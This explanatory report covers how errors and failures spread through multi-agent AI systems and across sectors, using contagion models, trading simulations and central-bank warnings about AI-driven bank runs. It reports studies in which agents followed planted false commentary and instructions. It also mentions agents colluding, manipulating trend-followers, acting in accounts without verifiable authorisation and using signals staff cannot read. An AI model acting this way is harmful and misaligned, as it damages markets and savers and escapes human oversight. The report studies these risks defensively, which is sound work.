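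The same experiments compared an error in the input shared by all agents with an error given to only one agent. Across the six workflows, the shared error lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. The single-agent error lowered it by about 2 to 4 points. In one team where all the agents could exchange messages, the shared error cut accuracy from 38% to 8%. An error in a shared source can thus do far more damage than one that has to spread by message, because no agent starts with the correct information.

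The largest model was the most accurate when no errors were planted, but it still lost 21 to 33 points when the whole team saw a planted error. Using a stronger model therefore does not fully protect a team from errors in a shared document.

### Why some groups amplify errors and others correct them

Xie and colleagues found that a planted notice spread through a whole team, while Jamshidi and colleagues found that a chain of agents removed errors. These results seem to conflict partly because the first study followed one claim and the second averaged over many. A team can reduce its errors on average and still carry one damaging error to the end.

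The agents also differed in how easily they could notice a mistake. An agent asked about photosynthesis can compare a colleague's answer with what it learned in training, and in the chains it could also reread the question. An agent told that its company has moved a data source knows nothing that would contradict the claim. In the telephone game, later agents could not restore a missing hedge because they had not seen the original story.

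Asking an agent to recheck its work does little if it has no new evidence. Xie and colleagues had agents review their own messages before sending them. When the planted false claims appeared to carry authority, the final product was free of the error in at most 19% of runs.

An error can keep spreading after the system detects it, because the correction has to reach everyone who would use the claim. A warning in a log does not help an agent that has already read the message. When one version of the researchers' defence checked claims but did not block the false ones, only 3% of runs ended without the error, compared with 2% with no defence.

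Where the check happens matters for the same reason. A central agent can stop a worker's error early, which is consistent with Kim and colleagues' comparison of coordination structures. But if the central agent makes the mistake, the error reaches every agent below it at once. The bank would do better to give its checker the newspaper article and the borrower's accounts than to add another agent that reads only the summary.

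### A tracing procedure

An organisation can find out how its own agents behave by planting harmless errors and following them:

1. Copy the team into a test environment with payments and outside messages switched off. Clear its memory between runs, so that a planted error cannot affect a later case.

2. Choose errors that test different things. A codeword shows where messages go. A false fact that the files contradict shows whether anyone checks, and one that nothing contradicts shows how far agents defer. A true statement containing "may" shows whether doubt survives.

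3. Plant one error in one place at a time: in the first agent, the central agent, a worker and then a document they all read. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) puts false information only in the role descriptions of chosen agents, so the others can receive it only through messages.

4. Run every case with and without the error, using the same settings. Run the clean version twice, because the agents' answers also vary by chance. Yu and colleagues settled on about 100 measurements per agent, which narrowed the uncertainty to roughly a fifth of what it was with five.

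5. Log where each claim first appeared, which messages repeated it, what evidence supports it and whether anyone has confirmed it. Xie and colleagues call this record a lineage graph and can also rebuild it from old logs. Record who received each task as well, because uncertain inputs can change how agents divide and route the work, as Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra (2026), in *Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems*, point out.

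6. Count an agent as affected if it states the error or reaches a conclusion that depends on it. An agent that mentions the claim in order to reject it is not affected.

7. Compare how often each agent passes the error on with how often it appears in the final result.

Suppose an insurer plants a wrong accident date in the output of the agent that reads claim forms. The original form, which the later agents can open, has the right date. After 100 runs, the log shows:

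| Agent | Runs in which it received the error | Runs in which it passed the error on | Pass-on rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy checker | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| Payout estimator | 70 | 63 | 90% |
| Final reviewer | 63 | 57 | 90% |

Multiplying the local rates gives a predicted final error rate of 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 57%. If the wrong date affected 80 final decisions instead of 57, and the clean runs did not contain it, the error must have travelled by a route that the log missed, such as shared notes. If the observed number matches the prediction, the insurer can see where a better check would help. The reviewer stopped only 6 of the 63 errors it received. If it stopped half of them, about 32 would get through.

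The agent whose output changes most may not be the one at fault. If the payout estimator receives the wrong date, its figure could be thousands of euros too low even though its sums are correct. Yu and colleagues tested a method that subtracts the part of each agent's decline that could be due to earlier agents. In 77% of cases, it identified the agent they had disabled, compared with 43% for choosing the agent with the largest local change. They disabled only the first agent in this test, so the method may do less well when a later agent is at fault.

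## Estimating how a shock crosses from one sector to another

An assessor can follow single claims through a log inside one organisation, but not across a whole economy, where nobody holds all the logs and much of what passes between sectors is goods, electricity and money. If a fault in a payments company's AI consultant makes the company reject a tenth of its transactions, some hauliers can't buy fuel and some shops can't pay for deliveries. To estimate how far such losses spread, an assessor needs a model of how much the sectors depend on each other. Three types of model each suit a different kind of link.

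| Family | Rule | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input–output | A sector loses its own direct damage plus a fixed share of other sectors' losses | A quick, cheap first estimate across many sectors | Losses grow in strict proportion, with no substitutes and no breaking point |
| Interdependent networks | A component works only if it connects to the main part of its own network and its partner in the other network works | Two infrastructures that need each other, such as power and communications | It assumes simpler, more random connections than real infrastructure has |
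| Financial networks | A firm pays its debts in full or, failing that, pays what it has | Losses that spread through unpaid debts | It needs data on who owes whom, and covers little besides debt |

### Adding up losses sector by sector

The economist Wassily Leontief won a Nobel Prize for a model of what industries buy from each other. Haimes and Jiang (2001), in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*, adapted it to failures. Their inoperability model describes each sector by the share of its normal output that it loses:

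x = Ax + f

Here f lists the losses that the shock causes directly, and x lists the total losses. The table A gives the fraction of each sector's loss that passes to each of the others. Losses from a common cause, such as a bad update that can damage several sectors at once, are included in f, while Ax gives the losses from contagion.

Suppose an assessor studies payments, electricity and freight, and settles on these invented fractions:

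| Sector that suffers | For each 1% lost in payments | For each 1% lost in electricity | For each 1% lost in freight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | – | 0.4% | 0 |
| Electricity | 0.1% | – | 0.1% |
| Freight | 0.3% | 0.3% | – |

A faulty consultant cuts payments by 10%. In the first round, electricity loses 1% and freight loses 3%. In the second round, payments loses another 0.4% because of electricity, electricity another 0.3% because of freight, and freight another 0.3% because of electricity. Later rounds get smaller, and the totals settle at 10.6% for payments, 1.4% for electricity and 3.6% for freight.

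*Fuzzy Consensus and Synchronization* (2011) writes out this round-by-round version and notes that the losses settle only if A is stable. That means its spectral radius, the measure of feedback that Xie and colleagues used for teams of agents, must be below 1. Here it is about 0.33. The assessor can then skip the rounds and solve for the totals directly, which makes it easy to compare several shocks:

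| Direct shock | Payments loses | Electricity loses | Freight loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to payments | 10.6% | 1.4% | 3.6% |
| 10% to electricity | 4.4% | 10.9% | 4.6% |
| 10% to freight | 0.4% | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| 10% to all three | 15.4% | 13.4% | 18.6% |

Apart from rounding, the last row is the sum of the other three. In a linear model, three shocks therefore have the same total effect whether they hit on one day or in different months. This is a serious defect when studying correlated failure, because the main worry is that shocks do more damage when they coincide.

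Most services can't run below a certain level. A depot with too few lorries misses its connections, and a grid with too little supply has to cut customers off. Suppose a sector stops completely once it has lost more than 15%. None of the three single shocks stops a sector, but the joint shock stops payments and freight. Electricity then loses 10% from each of them on top of its own 10%, for a total of 30%, so it stops too.

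With this rule, a tiny difference in the shock can decide the outcome. A joint shock of 8.0% causes a 14.9% loss in freight, and all three sectors keep running. At 8.1%, freight stops and causes the other two to stop as well. A shock to payments alone would have to reach about 14.2% to stop all three.

The rule also makes the frequency of joint shocks matter. If electricity and freight each suffer a 10% shock, freight's loss is 15.03%, just over the limit, and all three sectors stop. Suppose each sector has a 1% chance of such a shock in any week. If the shocks are independent, electricity and freight are both hit in the same week about once in 190 years. If a shared model causes one in ten of each sector's shocks, and always hits all three sectors at once, those shared shocks alone stop all three about once in 19 years.

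### Where the fractions come from

An assessor could ask engineers how much output each sector would lose, but such physical data are hard to get, so most users turn to national accounts. The University of Virginia's *The Interdependence of Infrastructures has Big Implications* describes using US trade data to estimate the effects of events such as the 2003 blackout in the north-east and Hurricane Katrina. The method is inexpensive and quick to compute, and Crowther and Haimes (2005) recommend it for those reasons. Dietzenbacher and Miller (2015), in *Reflections on the Inoperability Input–Output Model*, argue that it is a straightforward application of Leontief's standard model, so it also has that model's limits.

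The most serious weakness of trade data for studying AI consultants is that the data measure spending rather than dependence. A hospital may spend a thousandth of its budget on cloud services and still be unable to book a patient without them. The data also group firms by industry, so they don't show which banks use model A and which use model B.

Another difficulty is that the usual version traces falls in demand, whereas an outage is a fall in supply. Users get round this by entering lost capacity as lost demand, which can count the same loss twice. If each euro of final demand supports two euros of output and capacity halves in every industry, this shortcut gives a loss of 100% instead of 50%. In the three-sector example, a joint shock of 60% would reduce freight output by 112%, which is impossible.

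The fixed fractions also cannot represent substitution. When one payments company fails, customers may use another, which gains business. *Resilience of critical structures, infrastructures and communities* (2022) explains that computable general equilibrium models, which simulate prices and choices across an economy, can include such effects. These models need far more data, and an assessor needs different versions for the first week and the following year, because firms find more substitutes over time.

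The linear model leaves out substitutes, so it may overstate a small shock that rivals could absorb. But it may understate a large shock that also disables the rivals, so the omission is not a reliable safety margin.

### Networks that collapse together

Power stations and the computers that control them depend on each other, and failures passed between the two systems during a blackout in Italy in 2003. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models pairs of such networks. Each component depends on one partner in the other network, and it stops working if that partner fails or if it is cut off from the main cluster of its own network.

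Suppose five power stations, P1 to P5, are connected in a line in that order. Computers C1 to C5 each control the station with the same number and draw power from it. The computers are also cabled together in a line, but in the order C3, C1, C4, C5, C2.

1. Station P2 fails. That cuts P1 off from the other three stations, so P1 stops too.
2. Computers C1 and C2 lose power. C3's only cable ran to C1, so C3 drops out.
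3. Station P3 loses its computer. P4 and P5 still connect to each other, as do C4 and C5, and the cascade ends.

One failure has stopped three of the five stations. A map of the power network alone would have predicted the loss of two.

Buldyrev and colleagues calculated the exact point at which very large networks with random links fail completely. If each component has four links on average, a single network keeps a connected core until 75% of its components have failed, while two interdependent networks lose theirs when about 39% have failed. The single network's core shrinks gradually to nothing, but the coupled pair drops abruptly at the threshold, from about 31% of components working to practically none.

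Coupling two networks also turns highly connected hubs from a strength into a weakness. Hubs keep a single network connected when nodes fail at random, but in a coupled pair a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network and fail along with it.

Near the threshold, the cascade passes through many stages, so an operator who sees only a few new failures at each stage can't assume that it is dying out. The threshold is also less sharp in small networks, where the same number of failures may cause a collapse on one occasion and not on another.

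Few real systems match these assumptions. A power station may have several control computers, a battery and staff who can run it by hand, and engineers don't lay cables at random. *A Survey of Interdependency Models for Critical Infrastructure Networks* (2017) describes later versions of the model that allow one-way dependence and more than two networks. The 39% figure doesn't apply to any actual grid, but the model gives assessors a reason to consider the possibility of sudden collapse and to map both networks together.

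### Debts that absorb a small loss and spread a large one

In 2001 the economists Larry Eisenberg and Thomas Noe set out a standard rule for failures among firms that owe each other money. A firm pays its debts in full if it can, and otherwise divides what it has among its creditors in proportion to what it owes them. Because each firm's funds depend on what the others pay it, an assessor must solve for all the payments at once.

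Suppose four banks each owe €60 million to other banks and are owed the same amount. Each has a cushion of €10 million and pays its depositors before it pays other banks. They could lend to each other in two separate pairs, or each could divide its lending equally among the other three. A fault in a lending consultant then costs one bank €25 million, which uses up its cushion and leaves it €15 million short. If the banks are paired, its partner bears the whole shortfall and fails. If each bank lends to all the others, the other three lose €5 million each and survive.

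If the loss is €50 million instead, the shortfall is €40 million. The pair fails as before, but the other pair is untouched. In the fully linked group, each of the other banks loses at least €13.3 million, which is more than its cushion.

| Arrangement | Banks that fail after a €25 million loss | Banks that fail after a €50 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate pairs | 2 | 2 |
| All four linked | 1 | 4 |

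Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) established this pattern in general in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*. Dense links make a system more stable when shocks are small, but more fragile once shocks pass a certain size. In the example, that threshold is €40 million, the total of the four cushions. *Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2020), a survey of the field, describes such networks as "robust yet fragile", and cautions that the details depend on the model and on the contracts between institutions.

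Acemoglu and colleagues point out in an earlier version of their paper that the number of shocks matters as well as their size. Suppose three of the four banks use the same consultant and each loses €15 million on the same day. When the four banks are fully linked, the shortfalls pass back and forth until the fourth bank, which had no initial loss, is €15 million short and fails too. When they are linked in two pairs, the fourth bank survives. If the three losses had come years apart, giving the banks time to rebuild their cushions, each would have brought down only the bank that suffered it.

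This family of models handles simultaneous shocks better than the linear model does, but it covers only money, so it leaves out cases such as a hospital running out of medicines because a lorry went astray. The data are also hard to obtain because banks rarely publish what they owe each other.

### A fleet of agents on one model

All three families predate today's AI agents. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) borrows from the financial models to describe a fleet, a population of agents that may share a foundation model and affect each other. Nagaraj and Lee work at the US Federal Reserve but write in their own names, and they call the August paper preliminary. In their model, harm can become widespread in three ways.

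The simplest route is common exposure. Each agent causes some random harm of its own, and occasionally a common shock, such as a bad model update, adds to every agent's harm. In Nagaraj and Lee's example, the random harm averages 0.15 per agent, and the common shock adds 1 to each agent's harm in 3% of periods, so expected harm is 0.18 per agent. Risk managers care more about bad periods, so Nagaraj and Lee look at the average over the worst 5%. In a very large fleet, the random harm evens out at 0.15 and the shock occurs in three-fifths of those worst periods, so the average is 0.15 + 0.6, or 0.75. Adding more agents does not lower this average, just as adding correlated forecasters to a group does not reduce its risk below a floor. Without the common shock, the average would fall to 0.15.

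Contagion has the same threshold as the spread of errors between agents. Outbreaks stay small while cq, the average number of other agents to which an affected agent passes a fault, is below 1. When cq is 2, an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 80% of the fleet. Splitting the fleet into four isolated groups limits the outbreak to about 20% of the fleet if it starts in only one group, but a common cause can start outbreaks in all four.

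Nagaraj and Lee add a second route, in which a compromised agent persuades another to act. Suppose the technical route has a cq of 0.8, which looks safe on its own, and the persuasion route adds 0.4. The total is 1.2, and an outbreak that takes hold reaches 31% of the fleet. Adding the two values assumes that a persuaded agent can pass the fault on by both routes. If it can only persuade others, neither route reaches 1 and the outbreak stays small. This probably differs between systems, so an assessor should check whether persuaded agents write to files or tools that other agents use.

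The third mechanism is deference that rises under stress, and it needs no shared model at all. Let λ be the share of its peers' average harm that each agent adds to its own. Average harm is then:

random harm / (1 − λ)

With λ fixed at 0.5, harm doubles, but in a large fleet it is the same in every period. If λ is instead 0.1 in calm periods and 0.6 in the 3% of periods that are stressful, harm rises from 0.17 to 0.375 in the stressful periods, because all the agents start copying each other at the same time. Average harm is 0.29 over the worst 5% of periods and 0.17 overall. Using a different model for every agent wouldn't help, since the agents share only the conditions under which they interact.

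Nagaraj and Lee conjecture that agents become more deferential under stress, but nobody has yet shown this. They cite an experiment in which Hansen and Lee (2025) had language models play a trading game designed to reveal herding. The agents followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for finance professionals. This is reassuring about ordinary conditions, but agents instructed to maximise profit did begin to follow the crowd when that was profitable, so deference depends partly on the operator's instructions. Repeating the game with tight deadlines or conflicting information would test the conjecture directly.

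All the numbers in the fleet model are illustrative. Its most important parameter, the probability of a common shock, is also the hardest to estimate, because an industry may have had one fleet-wide failure or none. Aggregate data can't show which mechanism is at work, because a hidden common factor, contagion and deference all make the harm from different agents rise together.

The balance between the mechanisms should vary by sector. Nagaraj and Lee expect contagion to be weak among hospital triage assistants, which don't act on each other directly, so a bad update is the main danger there. Trading and payment agents also share the systems they trade and pay through, so one agent's fault can affect the others, and contagion matters more. But the model doesn't follow harm from one sector's output to another's. To trace that harm, an assessor can use the model to think about f, the direct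 losses that arrive together, and then use a sector model to estimate how those losses spread.

### A scenario for the electricity grid

A scenario can suggest links that a model leaves out. In December 2025, Darius and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS built one for an electricity grid full of AI agents. In it, agents in homes run appliances and sell solar power, others pool thousands of homes into a "virtual power plant", and agents at national and international level forecast demand and trade across borders.

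Some of the trouble in the scenario starts in the market, where a favourable forecast leads trading agents to buy. The price rises, and other agents buy because it is rising. News sites report the rise, which attracts more buyers. The price crashes when a power station fails or traders take their profits. Pricing agents may also learn to match each other's increases without agreeing to do so. A third kind of agent adds to the trouble by placing small orders that look like the start of a trend and profiting when others follow.

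A blackout can start with how agents communicate. Agents that learn together by reward can develop their own signals. A grid operator might welcome this, because one method that Darius and colleagues cite cut messages by 30% to 40% without harming voltage stability. But staff can't read these signals, which work best in the conditions where the agents learned them, so an attack or an unusual event can disrupt the agents' coordination. Protective functions then fail and the power goes out. Hospitals, transport and communications fail next, and engineers struggle to find the cause.

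Separate studies give some support for each step, but nobody has observed the whole chain, and Darius and colleagues give no probabilities for it. The private signals come from agents trained together for one task. Consultants built on language models mostly exchange ordinary text or standard formats, so that step applies less to them. The link from a price crash to a loss of supply is also weak, because grid operators keep reserves for sudden changes. The scenario is most useful as a list of connections to check, for example by asking whether staff could still run the grid if the agents' messages stopped.

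In their other scenario, set in welfare, agents representing public authorities and citizens exchange assessments of people, and an early mistake about someone spreads until it works like a social score that nobody designed. Darius and colleagues know of no such multi-agent system in use in welfare.

The blackouts cited as real examples did not involve AI agents. In Italy in 2003, a grid failure spread to communications and back to the grid, and in Ukraine in 2015, a coordinated cyberattack cut power to about 225,000 households. The CrowdStrike and Amazon outages did cross sectors, but through faulty software and automation. The AI providers' outages of September 2026 cut customers off from models without any agent making a bad decision. These events are good evidence that shared technology can disrupt many sectors at once, but an assessor shouldn't use them to estimate how often AI agents'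 own decisions would do so.

### Putting an estimate together

An assessor can still produce a useful range from the dependency list and a few interviews:

1. Choose one shared item and one fault, such as model A misreading invoices for two days. Estimate the direct loss in every sector that uses it, and enter those losses together.

2. Fix the duration before asking about dependence. Hauliers with full tanks may hardly notice a payments failure on the first day, but could be unable to refuel by the fourth. Ask operators how much output they would lose over that period, and compare their answers with what happened in past outages.

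3. Solve the linear model first. If any loss comes out above 100%, the shock is too large for it.

4. Ask each operator at what level the service would have to stop, add those limits and solve again. Use a network or debt model for any link where the linear rule is clearly wrong.

5. Repeat the calculation with smaller and larger fractions. In the three-sector example, halving every fraction reduces freight's loss from the joint shock to 13.5%, and nothing stops. Doubling them means that a 10% shock to electricity alone is enough to stop it. An assessor with fractions this uncertain should report both results instead of a single figure.

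6. Make a separate estimate from recorded losses and compare the two. Nagaraj and Lee suggest treating a persistent gap as a sign of a missing link. In their simulation, observable factors such as the concentration of suppliers explained 95% of the variation in risk when nothing was hidden, but only 53% when the researchers added a channel that those factors didn't capture.

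## Stress-testing markets in which many AI agents trade

Financial markets have many recorded losses against which an assessor could check a model of spreading failures, while most other sectors have few. Exchanges log orders and trades, regulators investigate crashes, and automated trading programs have already failed together more than once. Researchers can also simulate a market, set a share's true value, and measure how far its price differs from that value. They can't do this with a real share because its true value is a matter of opinion.

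The past failures came before today's AI agents, but they show how firms can bring each other down without exchanging a single message.

### August 2007: funds with similar portfolios

Quantitative funds use statistical models to choose shares. A common type buys shares that its model rates as cheap and sells short those it rates as expensive, borrowing and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. When the whole market moves, gains on one side should roughly offset losses on the other. These funds therefore seemed safe enough to run on a lot of borrowed money.

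In the week of 6 August 2007, many quantitative long/short equity funds made record losses, although the US stock market as a whole ended the week slightly higher. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of this type. Without borrowing, it lost about 6.9% from Tuesday to Thursday and gained 5.9% on the Friday. A fund that had bought $4 of shares and sold $4 short for every $1 of its own money would have lost about 27% by Thursday, and if it had then cut its positions, it would also have missed much of the recovery.

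Khandani and Lo infer that at least one large fund sold off its portfolio quickly, probably because it needed cash or wanted to reduce its risk. It may have faced a margin call, a lender's demand for more collateral. Its sales pushed down the prices of shares similar funds owned, and its purchases pushed up the prices of shares they had sold short. Those funds then lost money too, and some had to sell.

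In a follow-up with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2011) used trading records to date two bursts of selling. A small one ran from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August, and a longer one ran from the opening until 1 p.m. on 6 August. They also simulated a market maker, a firm that stands ready to both buy and sell. The simulated firm made money before and after that week but lost heavily during it, which suggests that real market makers began withdrawing their money on 8 August. This evidence is indirect because funds keep their holdings secret.

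Whether such selling dies out can depend on the number of similar funds. Suppose several funds each hold €1 billion of the same shares, with €100 million of their own money, and their lenders let them hold shares worth at most ten times their own money. If the price falls by 1%, each fund loses €10 million. With €90 million left, it may hold only €900 million of shares, so it has to sell €90 million. Suppose also that every €300 million of sales lowers the price by another 1%. With three funds, the price falls by a further 0.9%, then 0.7%, then 0.5%, and the selling fades. With four, the next two falls are 1.2% and 1.3%, so the selling grows. No fund could tell from its own accounts which of these would happen, because that depends on what the others hold.

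### May 2010: programs that reacted to each other

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss soon afterwards. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* that the crash briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value.

Staff of the two US market regulators found that a fund manager had used a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts track the price of the whole market. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and then quickly sold them to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

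This reselling raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. If the market trades 10,000 contracts in a minute, a program set to sell 9% of the volume sells 900. If firms pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 20,000, it sells 1,800, although no new long-term buyer has arrived. Prices began to recover after the exchange's system paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Meanwhile, many market-making programs had stopped trading in individual shares, and a few shares in large companies sold for one cent.

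People still disagree about how much the single order mattered. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with placing sell orders he never meant to complete, including on the day of the crash. Whatever started the fall, the high-speed firms clearly made it worse by reacting to each other.

### Do more capable models trade more alike?

Ross and colleagues, who include the Andrew Lo of the 2007 study, tested whether traders built on language models behave alike. They split each agent's order into two parts:

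order = λ × (value − price) + remainder

The first part is corrective because it pushes the price towards the share's true value. If a share is worth $120 and costs $100, this part is the agent's buying in response to the $20 gap. λ measures how strongly the agent responds to a gap. The remainder is everything else, such as reactions to a recent trend, a news story or a shortage of cash. If different agents' remainders are correlated, they leave a risk floor, just as correlated forecasts do.

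The researchers gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers to each scenario, removed the part that the gap explained and correlated the remainders for each of the 21 pairs of models. Pairs of more capable models had more strongly correlated remainders, whether the researchers measured capability by a general exam or by rankings from people who compared chatbots' answers. Sharing a provider made no clear difference. Together, capability and shared provider explained 58% of the variation in correlation between pairs when the exam was the measure of capability, and 48% when the rankings were.

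One model's remainder had a variance of 0.021, and averaging any number of models could not reduce it below 0.010. This implies an average correlation of about 0.48 between the models' remainders, so even a huge group of such traders would reduce the variance only about as much as two independent ones.

Ross and colleagues have too little data to support their conclusion that using more providers would not address the main cause of the correlation. They list eight models, two each from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but their 21 pairs cover only seven models, so only three pairs share a provider. The pairs also overlap, since each model appears in six of them, which makes the link with capability look more certain than it is. The far larger study by Kim, Garg and colleagues did find that the provider mattered.

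A correlated remainder is also not necessarily a mistake, as Ross and colleagues acknowledge. Two good traders might both respond sensibly to a falling trend, and this method would count their agreement as non-corrective. Whether the agreement does harm depends on the soundness of the information behind it, which the researchers tested next.

### Sound information and false commentary

The researchers simulated a market in one asset for 100 rounds. Its true value started at 100, rose to 120 after about a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two-thirds. Some of the traders were language-model agents, which saw recent prices, their own cash and shares, and a slightly noisy estimate of the true value. The rest bought and sold at random. After each round, the price moved according to this rule:

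new price = old price + δ × (amount bought − amount sold) / number of traders

A larger δ represents a market where large orders move the price more. The main measure was tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value.

With sound information, more AI trading made prices more accurate. Tracking error fell steadily as agents replaced random traders, for all three models tested. When agents did all the trading, the results were:

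| Model | Response to a gap (λ) | Tracking error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 |

Sonnet was the most capable of the three by both measures, but it did worst because it placed smaller orders for the same gap. Cautious trading may benefit the trader's owner but correct prices slowly.

In the next test, the researchers added eight comments to what every agent read in every round. In one version, the comments were ordinary and mixed. In the other, all eight were claims that the estimate of the true value was 25% to 30% too high, with instructions to trade on a lower figure. An agent that believed these claims and saw an estimate of 120 would put the true value at 92 to 96, so it would sell at a price of 100 when it should have bought.

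False commentary caused the agents to worsen price accuracy instead of improving it. Tracking error rose with the agents' share of the market, and when agents did all the trading, it reached five to seven times the level with random traders alone. Every order had pushed the price towards its true value under ordinary commentary, but only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did so under false commentary. Price swings also grew with the agents' share under both kinds of commentary, so a market can become less steady even when its average prices are accurate.

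The multiple of five to seven reflects the agents' obedience to a repeated instruction as well as any instability in the market. If every agent simply followed the commentary, the price would settle about a fifth below the true value. The agents had no company accounts or second source to check the commentary against, and real commentary is rarely unanimous for so long.

The simulation was also small, with one asset and only five runs of each combination with sound information and three with commentary. Each market used only one model, so the experiment didn't test how a mixture of models would respond. The market maker always quoted prices with the same 0.5% spread and never withdrew, and the traders could not borrow, so neither the 2007 mechanism nor the 2010 one could have developed. A real market might therefore do worse.

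Ross and colleagues sketch a similar problem in medical billing, where hospitals' agents push claims up and insurers' agents push payments down. The agents on each side could share a habit, such as linking a certain diagnosis code with a high payment, but the researchers have not tested this.

### Evidence from shared documents and fund holdings

Agents may also trade in similar ways when they read the same sources, even if nobody plants a false story. In *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, Song varied only the share of retrieved documents that trading agents had in common. The agents saw the same minute-by-minute cryptocurrency prices, followed the same conservative risk limits and could not communicate. The average correlation between their actions rose from 0.04 when they had no documents in common to 0.41 when they had all of them in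 common.

For ten agents, that is a drop from about seven independent traders to about two. The agents' combined holdings also became more volatile, while their average profits did not consistently improve. But Song replayed past prices, so the agents' orders could not affect them. The experiment is therefore good evidence of herding, but it provides little evidence of how far a market would fall as a result.

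Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, looked for effects in real portfolios. They used 99.5 million holdings that 10,957 US institutional managers reported from 2013 to 2024, together with a model of how AI trading enlarges extreme losses:

coupling = (share using AI × correlation of their signals × feedback) / price impact

amplification = 1 / (1 − coupling)

Feedback is the harm that a fall in a company's share price does to the company itself, for example by making borrowing more expensive. Price impact is how far an order moves the price. Meng and Chen put the share of managers using AI at 0.70, the correlation at 0.60 and the feedback at 0.28, and arrive at a coupling between 0.15 and 0.35. In that range, extreme losses are 18% to 54% larger than without AI.

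The model produced these percentages, and nobody has observed them in a crash. The figure of 0.70 is inferred from how similar portfolios have become, so it is not evidence that AI made them similar. The formula also has price impact in the denominator, so losses grow more when orders move prices less, which is the opposite of what happened in August 2007. Meng and Chen describe a fall in price impact as a loss of market depth, although their list of symbols defines price impact as the inverse of depth.

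Meng and Chen's comparison of calm and stressful quarters is more direct. Among managers that did not use AI, returns varied 1.41 times as much from one manager to another in stressful quarters as in calm ones. Among AI users the ratio was 1.08, statistically indistinguishable from no change. This fits the idea that AI users err together in both calm and stressful quarters, but only weakly, as Meng and Chen partly concede, because the data are quarterly and cover few crises. The reports also leave out short positions, and most of the period predates AI agents that could trade.

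Their model predicts that when most managers rely on similar AI, everyday price swings can shrink while extreme ones grow. A long calm spell would then be poor evidence of safety, and a test that reported only average volatility would rate the more dangerous market as safer.

### Well-informed agents can do harm too

In the simulations by Ross and colleagues, agents with sound information improved prices, but that may not hold if agents plan several moves ahead. Research by the finance professors Itay Goldstein and Winston Wei Dou indicates that informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors, who buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026). Speculators who know that a share is worth €100 could bid it up to €105, wait for these investors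 to push it to €115, and sell to them.

Every speculator in this example knows the true value, so neither better data nor a test of each agent's accuracy would prevent the harm. In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, raised the related concern that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). A simulated market needs some trend-following investors, because without them the manipulation in this example has no victims and the test cannot detect it.

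### Deposits that move in minutes

Agents that manage household savings could also cause bank runs, in which many depositors withdraw at once and the bank cannot sell its assets quickly enough to pay them. Runs can be fast even without AI agents. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, in one day, and the bank failed.

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned on 16 November 2026 that AI agents could speed up bank runs. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports his warning that an agent might move money automatically if it noticed that another bank paid more interest or detected signs of financial strain. Runs could then unfold within minutes, according to *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026) in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞. Barr added that large banks had already found agents trying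 to act in retail accounts without verifiable authorisation.

Deposit insurance helps with only one of these triggers. Customers with insured savings have little reason to pull their money out of a weak bank, but an agent seeking the best rate will move insured money as readily as uninsured money.

The speed of withdrawals can determine whether a bank runs out of cash, even if the total withdrawn is the same. Suppose a bank has €10 billion of deposits and €1 billion of cash, and can raise another €500 million an hour by borrowing or selling assets. If €2 billion leaves steadily over three hours, the bank can pay, because it will have had €2.5 billion available by then. If the same €2 billion leaves in ten minutes, the bank runs out of cash about halfway through. In this example, agents that all respond to the same trigger would have to control about 11% of deposits to exhaust the bank's cash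 in ten minutes.

That share is the main point of disagreement. Experts who spoke to Crosman (2026) for *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* expect technical hurdles and depositors' inertia to stop Meta's Muse or any similar agent from moving everyone's deposits soon. Most people leave their money in one account for years, even when another bank pays more interest. Some banks have also restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts.

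Customers' inertia protects banks for now, but only until customers let agents move their deposits. A customer has to make the effort once, to switch the agent on, and the agent can then move money without further effort from the customer. A popular app that offered automatic saving could therefore change the risk within months. Regulators would benefit from tracking the share of deposits that agents can move, and how many of those agents run on the same model or use the same trigger.

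### How central banks see the risk

Central banks currently treat this as a growing risk rather than a present danger. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee judged in November 2026 that AI agents still have a limited role in the functions that matter most to the financial system. The committee warned that wider use could speed up movements of deposits and investments, even if each agent works as its owner intended. It wants safeguards to grow as agents gain authority.

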